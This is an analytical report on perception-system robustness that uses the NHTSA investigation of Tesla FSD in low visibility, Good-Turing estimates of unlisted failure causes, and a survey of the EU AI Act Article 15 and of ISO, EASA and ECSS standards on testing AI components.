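NHTSA has counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured, and is examining six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings are preliminary. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

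The timing of the warnings matters because the driver is the fallback. At 60 miles per hour on a dry road, a driver who reacts in one second needs about 77 metres to stop, so the warning has to come almost 3 seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle. A warning one second before impact would leave that driver no time to brake. A driver who takes 3 seconds to look up and understand the situation needs about 130 metres, or nearly 5 seconds of warning.

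Tesla started developing an update to the system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* overstates this estimate by reporting that the update would have affected three. Even in those three cases, the update might not have prevented the crash.

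Three out of nine is also a poor estimate of how well the updated monitor works, because with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. All nine cases are crashes, so they can't show how often the monitor gives a timely warning that prevents one. NHTSA is concerned that the updated system may also fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly.

#### Tesla's position

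According to The Independent, Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers that the system can't drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. This argument is partly persuasive for fog, because drivers can see it. But they can't tell how much fog or glare has degraded the cameras, and may reasonably assume that the cameras still work well enough if the car continues without a warning. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD.

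Tesla has also said publicly that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes, according to the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA has asked for the test results. Reading the sensor's raw light counts could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover light that dust or fog kept from reaching the camera.

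Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended using only cameras. In private messages published by Fred Lambert, who edits the news site Electrek, Musk wrote that ordinary radar made the combined signal noisier and the car less safe, but conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), which is openly critical of Tesla, repeats the exchange. It also infers from the title of an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards that cameras miss. That is possible, but the title alone is little evidence of what the document contains.

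Tesla also points to its overall crash rate. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, and about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Even if the comparison is fair, the figures average over all driving, so the crash rate in low sun could still be high.

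#### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, several of which ask for the figures that a fallback requirement needs. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, Tesla must give the time

- from when an obscurity comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
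- from first detection to the driver's alert
- from the alert to disengagement

NHTSA also asked for detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for counts of the monitor's correct alarms, false alarms, correct non-alarms and misses. It limited the inquiry to conditions the car can't compensate for, because wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. Engineers could design a fallback the same way, so that the car tries cleaning the lens or adjusting the exposure before it gives up control.

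Two of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-off between false alarms and misses. In one, NHTSA asked about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any increase in misses. In the other, it asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update, and whether Tesla had tested the effect on drivers.

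The fallback also depends on whether the driver is watching. Tesla mainly checks this with a cabin camera, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that, according to the owner's manual, the check doesn't activate when the driver wears sunglasses. Drivers are most likely to wear them in bright sun, so the same glare could degrade the front cameras and disable the check on the driver. This is a shared cause like the one described earlier for cameras and radars.

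Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", driver alerts and changes to reduce false alarms. The requests about response times, detection distances and the monitor's error counts were still due on August 12. A Digital Trends timeline that runs beyond mid-October lists no recall or closure. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall.

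### Conditions that nobody listed

NHTSA's investigation covers fog, glare and airborne dust. The stop-sign table has rows for fog and glare but none for dust. A detector could pass in all 1,728 cells and still fail on a dusty farm road. The test report would still show complete coverage, because coverage is measured only over the levels on the list.

A general objection to such requirements is that the list will always be incomplete. A road is an open world, where new objects, kinds of damage and combinations keep appearing, and engineers can list only what they have seen or can imagine. A safety case that depends on the list will therefore always have a gap of unknown size. Better methods for making the first list can reduce the gap, but engineers still can't tell how much of it remains.

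Random sampling gives some protection against unlisted conditions. If the 59 samples in a cell come from randomly chosen real approaches, they contain unlisted conditions in proportion to how often those occur. A condition present in 5% of approaches has a 95% chance of turning up at least once, but one present in 1 in 1,000 approaches has only about a 6% chance. Staged tests and simulations don't give this protection, since they contain only what someone decided to include.

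#### Estimating the unseen

Engineers can estimate how much is missing from how often new conditions still appear. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime work on codebreaking. If *n* observations fall into different types, and *n*₁ of those types have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation belongs to a type never seen before is approximately

*P*(new) ≈ *n*₁ / *n*.

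To see why, imagine removing one observation at random. If its type appeared only once, the remaining observations don't contain that type, so it would have counted as new. This is true of *n*₁ of the *n* observations.

Suppose engineers investigate 200 missed stop signs and find these causes:

| Cause | Misses |
|---|---|
| Low sun | 74 |
| Fog | 51 |
| Branches over the sign | 32 |
| Dirt on the lens | 21 |
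| Faded sign | 12 |
| Snow on the sign | 4 |
| Six other causes, once each | 6 |

The estimate is 6/200, so about 3% of future misses will have a cause that isn't yet on the list. The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly range from under 1% to about 5%. If the car misses one sign in 5,000, new causes would account for about one miss in every 167,000 signs.

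Engineers can also freeze the list and test it on new data. If they investigate another 299 misses and every one has a listed cause, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of misses have an unlisted cause.

Both calculations depend on how analysts define a type. If they count a spider's web as dirt on the lens, there is one fewer cause that appeared only once, and the list looks more complete. The categories should therefore be narrow enough that testing one example gives evidence about the others in its category. Both calculations also assume that future driving resembles the driving that produced the data, so a count from Arizona provides little evidence about the causes that will appear in a Norwegian winter.

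The estimate gives a missed sign in an empty car park the same weight as one at a busy junction, so a small share of misses can still cause much of the harm. It also includes only recorded failures, so a list can look complete when it isn't. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

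#### Updating the list after release

Manufacturers can add new dimensions as cars encounter them, without waiting for crashes. A car with a map of known stop signs can record each approach where the detector finds no sign but the map shows one. Some of these records will reflect errors in the map, but the rest are misses that engineers can investigate. A driver who brakes suddenly while the system is engaged gives similar evidence.

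Delay is the main weakness. In the Tesla case, seven months passed between the fatal crash in November 2023 and the start of work on the update. Suppose a fleet covers 10 million miles a day and a newly discovered problem causes one dangerous failure every 100 million miles. Over seven months, it would cause about 21 such failures before work on a remedy began. An upkeep requirement should therefore set a deadline for investigating each serious failure and specify when the manufacturer must restrict the system until a remedy is ready.

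Software updates can also invalidate old test results. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that Tesla began releasing a new version to early users on November 21, 2026. Tesla claims that this version handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. It has an upgraded vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images, and this change could alter the system's performance in every cell, including those where the old version did well.

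Replaying recorded approaches through the new software is an easy way to find such setbacks. But the recordings become a weaker test each time developers use them to improve the detector, so engineers need to keep adding new ones. They also need to check that each remedy works on the road. Tesla updated about 2 million cars in 2023 to prevent misuse of Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system. According to Digital Trends, NHTSA opened a review the following April after crashes in cars that already had the update.

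Updating the list doesn't protect the people involved in the first failure of each kind. It is also slow for very rare conditions, because each may appear only once in years of driving. By the time a second case reveals a pattern, the manufacturer may have replaced the software several times.

#### Narrowing the operating domain

A manufacturer can reduce the number of unlisted conditions by limiting where and when the system drives. Suppose a shuttle follows one fixed loop with 12 stop signs, 20 times a day. In a year it makes 87,600 approaches, or 7,300 to each sign. Repeated approaches to the same sign are much better evidence for the shuttle than for an ordinary car, because the shuttle only has to recognise those 12 signs. Engineers can also inspect each sign and trim the branches around it.

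Tesla has marketed FSD as nearly unrestricted. In its request, NHTSA quotes the company's statement that the system "works wherever it's available" and Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". Such a wide domain makes an incomplete list more dangerous. It also makes it harder to define what the monitor must do, because engineers have no stated limit at which the car must slow down or hand over control.

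Unexpected conditions can still arise in a narrow domain. For example, a delivery van can park in front of one of the shuttle's signs, or a resident can hang festive lights on a sign. The limits also cover only listed conditions, so they can't exclude one that nobody has thought of. Even for listed conditions, they work only if the car detects that it has crossed a limit. A low speed helps with both problems because it reduces the harm from a mistake, whatever the cause.

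Restrictions also make a service less useful, so operators usually want to relax them once the shuttle has a good record. But that record applies only to the first loop. If the operator adds a second neighbourhood, causes that never appeared on the first loop may be common there, so the operator has to estimate unseen causes again with data from the new streets.

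## What do standards and regulators require?

Estimating unseen causes before adding a new neighbourhood is good practice for a shuttle operator, but the law usually doesn't require it. European law requires some AI systems to be robust and leaves the test conditions and pass marks to the companies that build them. Technical standards add procedures, but they are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires them. The word "shall" in a standard binds only companies that claim to follow it.

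### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the EU market or into service there. This includes providers outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

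Tamponi and colleagues point out that Article 15 gives no parameters, measures or thresholds. A company selling a cancer classifier couldn't learn from it whether slides from different scanners need separate tests, or how many cancers the classifier may miss at each hospital. Article 9 comes closer to requiring a list of dimensions, because it requires providers to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks. Differences in stain colour are well known, so the company would have to consider them, but it could still choose the range of stains to test and the pass mark.

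#### Which systems the duty covers

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it has a use listed in Annex III, for example in education or employment, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a safety component. Its intended purpose, which the provider determines, must now be to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A camera intended to stop lift doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, but the same camera would not if the provider intended it only to count passengers and make the lift run more efficiently.

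Cars and aircraft come under Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to products such as a stop-sign detector for cars. The EU must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide to the changes. Medical devices remain in Section A, where the Act applies alongside product law, but the Commission can limit particular duties if product law already gives equivalent protection.

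The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

#### The missing robustness standard

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into something a provider can test. Following one is voluntary, but once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for changing the law.

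The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, arrived in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which concerns quality management, but not with Article 15. A company could therefore keep excellent records under EN 18286 without testing its product in conditions such as fog.

Robustness now appears to have its own standard. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a Part 5 on robustness, planned as EN 18229-5, with a start date of 4 August 2026. A separate DIN page still calls Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract describes a standard on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg, also lists Part 2 as transparency and has no part on robustness. The committee therefore seems to have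 made robustness a separate part during the summer.

That left just under 16 months until the rules for Annex III systems apply. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request. The robustness part should be quicker if the committee can reuse earlier drafts, but it could easily be late. If it is, providers would still have to comply with Article 15 and justify their own dimensions, tests and thresholds, without a presumption of conformity.

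### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Its parts differ greatly in how much they demand.

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 is a technical report that gives background on existing assessment methods, which it sorts into statistical, formal and empirical ones. It sets no requirements for developers to meet. CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) adopted it in Europe without changes. Part 2, published internationally in 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. According to CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, it covers how to select, apply and manage these methods. The developer still chooses which property to prove and over what range of inputs.

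Part 3 comes closest to requiring a list of dimensions. ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft would require an organisation to document the system's intended domain and its relevant attributes, and to set thresholds before the assessment. It only recommends a formal description of each type of disturbance, including its variability and intensity, so ranges such as "visibility from 200 to 300 metres" would not be compulsory. The draft gives no numerical thresholds.

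An organisation would also have to say whether it is testing conditions inside or outside the intended domain. In one of the draft's examples, a speech recogniser is designed for German as spoken in Germany, so noise from a poor microphone is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. The distinction is useful, but the developer defines the domain, so a company that expects poor results for Austrian speakers could exclude them and still report that the product is robust throughout its domain.

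The rule on thresholds has a similar weakness. An organisation that sets no threshold at the start of the project may set one during development, based on a "baseline performance evaluation". Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs in clear weather and 83% in fog. A developer who has already seen these results could allow a drop of 15 percentage points, and the detector would pass. The developer would have to justify the figure in writing, but an assessor would need the hazard analysis to tell whether 15 points is safe.

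The draft has stronger provisions for the period after release. Organisations would have to collect representative data regularly while the system is in use and test it against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. The draft also recommends checking robustness again when developers change a network's numerical precision to fit smaller hardware.

Even full compliance with the series would not create a presumption of conformity with Article 15. The EU would first have to adopt the standard as a harmonised one and cite it in the Official Journal.

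### Cars, aircraft and spacecraft

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It extends existing car-safety standards, including ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without a fault, to components that use AI. The manufacturer defines the component's input space, derives its safety requirements from the vehicle's, and gathers evidence that the component meets them. Like AMLAS, which takes the same general approach, ISO/PAS 8800 sets no particular fog density or detection rate. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues more quickly than a full international standard and must review after three years.

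Aviation is stricter because a new aircraft design needs the regulator's approval before it can enter service. But the usual software standards fit learned components badly. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other organisations, explains why. An assessor can check the instructions in conventional software against a specification, but a learned component has no comparable instructions. The white paper names robustness as one of seven main challenges for certification, along with "specifiability", the difficulty of stating completely what the component should do.

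Guidance from the aviation regulator EASA addresses this partly through the ODD. EASA leaves the applicant for approval to propose the operating parameters and their limits, giving a range of values for each numerical parameter and a list of permitted values for each categorical one. The ODD then becomes one of the requirements on the learned model, alongside those for safety and performance. An applicant who follows the guidance must therefore produce something much like the stop-sign table.

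ED-324/ARP6983 is the aviation industry's attempt at a standard process for developing and certifying such components. It is a joint project of EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and its American counterpart, SAE. Some contributors to the white paper also belonged to the EUROCAE group. An industry document has no legal force by itself and helps an applicant only where the regulator accepts it as a way to show compliance.

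ECSS, through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards for space projects, gives advice but no requirements in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024). The handbook doesn't cover category A software, the class whose failure would do the most harm. It adopts EASA's definition of the ODD and recommends checking that images cover the expected range of conditions, such as brightness, including the worst cases. It also recommends testing difficult parts of a range separately. For a classifier that has to work in varying light, engineers would put the darkest images in a separate test set and measure performance on it.

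The handbook does offer a numerical guide. It suggests aiming for an F1 score above 0.9 and discarding models below 0.8, although it notes that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector with 98% precision and 84% recall has an F1 score of 0.905. It would meet the guide's higher threshold while missing 16 of every 100 objects, more than the 5% of frames that SR1 allows for stop signs. A single threshold for all applications is easy to check, but it can't replace one derived from the hazard.

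ECSS and the ISO/IEC draft also give conflicting advice on altered images. ECSS recommends keeping them out of the main test set, while the draft uses images with added noise as an example of test data. A company could satisfy both by holding back an unaltered test set and reporting results on altered copies separately.

### What each instrument leaves to the developer

| Instrument | Who has to follow it | What it specifies | What the developer decides |
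|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | an appropriate level of robustness | dimensions, ranges, measures and thresholds |
| EN 18229-5 (in development) | nobody yet; voluntary once published | robustness requirements to support Article 15, still being written | not yet settled |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2 | voluntary | an overview of methods; a method for using proof | what to test or prove, and over what range |
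| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (December 2025 draft) | voluntary | a documented domain, justified thresholds, repeated tests in use | the attributes, their ranges and every numerical value |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary | a process for deriving safety requirements and evidence | dimensions, ranges and thresholds |
| EASA guidance | applicants who use it to seek approval | an ODD with ranges or permitted values | the parameters, their limits and the thresholds |
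| ED-324/ARP6983 | applicants who choose it, where the regulator accepts it | a development and certification process | the ODD and the thresholds |
| ECSS handbook | voluntary; each space project sets its own rules | an ODD, tests on difficult ranges, a rule of thumb for F1 | the parameters, their limits and the final threshold |

The FDA's draft on pulse oximeters is the most specific document in this area, though it isn't binding either. It provides much of the content for the last column because it covers one kind of device with one well-understood output.

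### Should the rules be general or domain-specific?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards leave providers too much choice. A provider who can choose the disturbances, the measure and the threshold can formally comply by passing a test that has little to do with how the system will fail. They also object that the planned robustness standards concentrate on neural networks and largely neglect other kinds of AI. Many standards are also behind a paywall, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what a claim of compliance means.

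Tamponi and colleagues think the EU's own instructions conflict. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply to all sectors, with special ones only where strictly necessary, yet expects the general requirements to be prescriptive enough to guide particular tests, which they consider hardly feasible. In its formal request to the standards bodies, which better supports their case, the Commission allows specifications for particular domains and asks for at least a range of technical options that providers can assess and apply.

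Their proposal has several layers:

- General standards would define terms and shared principles.
- Standards for each domain would list the relevant disturbances, with their causes and possible remedies, and link them to the use, the data and the type of model.
- A public repository would collect current tests, measures and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions.
- Regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions, would check what benchmarks miss.

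A domain layer can add tests that a general standard would be unlikely to mention. For example, radiation can flip a bit in a spacecraft's memory, so the ECSS space handbook suggests flipping bits in the model's stored parameters and measuring the effect. However, Tamponi and colleagues don't work out a full list for any domain, and they offer no evidence on how providers behave under general standards. Little such evidence exists yet because the high-risk duties have not taken effect.

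#### Lists that age, and lists that limit testing

General rules last longer than specific ones. Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while the first harmonised standard took years. A duty to identify every foreseeable disturbance would have covered flicker from LED signs before anyone thought to add it to a catalogue. General rules also cover products that fit no existing domain, and a few common standards are easier to maintain than dozens of separate ones. The proposed repository would reduce the delay, but new entries would only be informative until the standards bodies updated the official text. Until then, a provider who used a better method from the repository would gain no legal presumption of conformity from it.

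A fixed list can also discourage developers from looking further. If passing ten listed tests brings a presumption of conformity, an eleventh test costs money and can only produce bad news. Nobody has measured this effect for robustness standards. Benchmarks suggest that it is a real risk, since developers raised their ImageNet-C scores by training on similar alterations. Even so, vague rules can lead to less testing still, as the response to the FDA's 2013 recommendation on skin tones suggests. (That recommendation was voluntary, so a binding general duty might have worked better.)

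The stronger arrangement combines a domain-specific minimum list with a general duty to search for anything it omits. Every provider would have to start from the same list, document its search, and add what it found. A detector that passed every listed test would still fail the assessment if its maker had ignored a known problem with dusty roads.

Some parts of a domain standard would also age much more slowly than others. Sensor faults and benchmark images change with the technology, but the way fog removes contrast does not. A road-vehicle standard could therefore fix how to measure visibility, rain and glare, and how to count independent samples, and leave the list of faults to a repository that is kept up to date. The pass mark is harder to standardise because it depends on the car's speed, braking and other sensors. The standard could instead require the manufacturer to publish how it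 calculated the pass mark from the hazard, so that an assessor can check the calculation.
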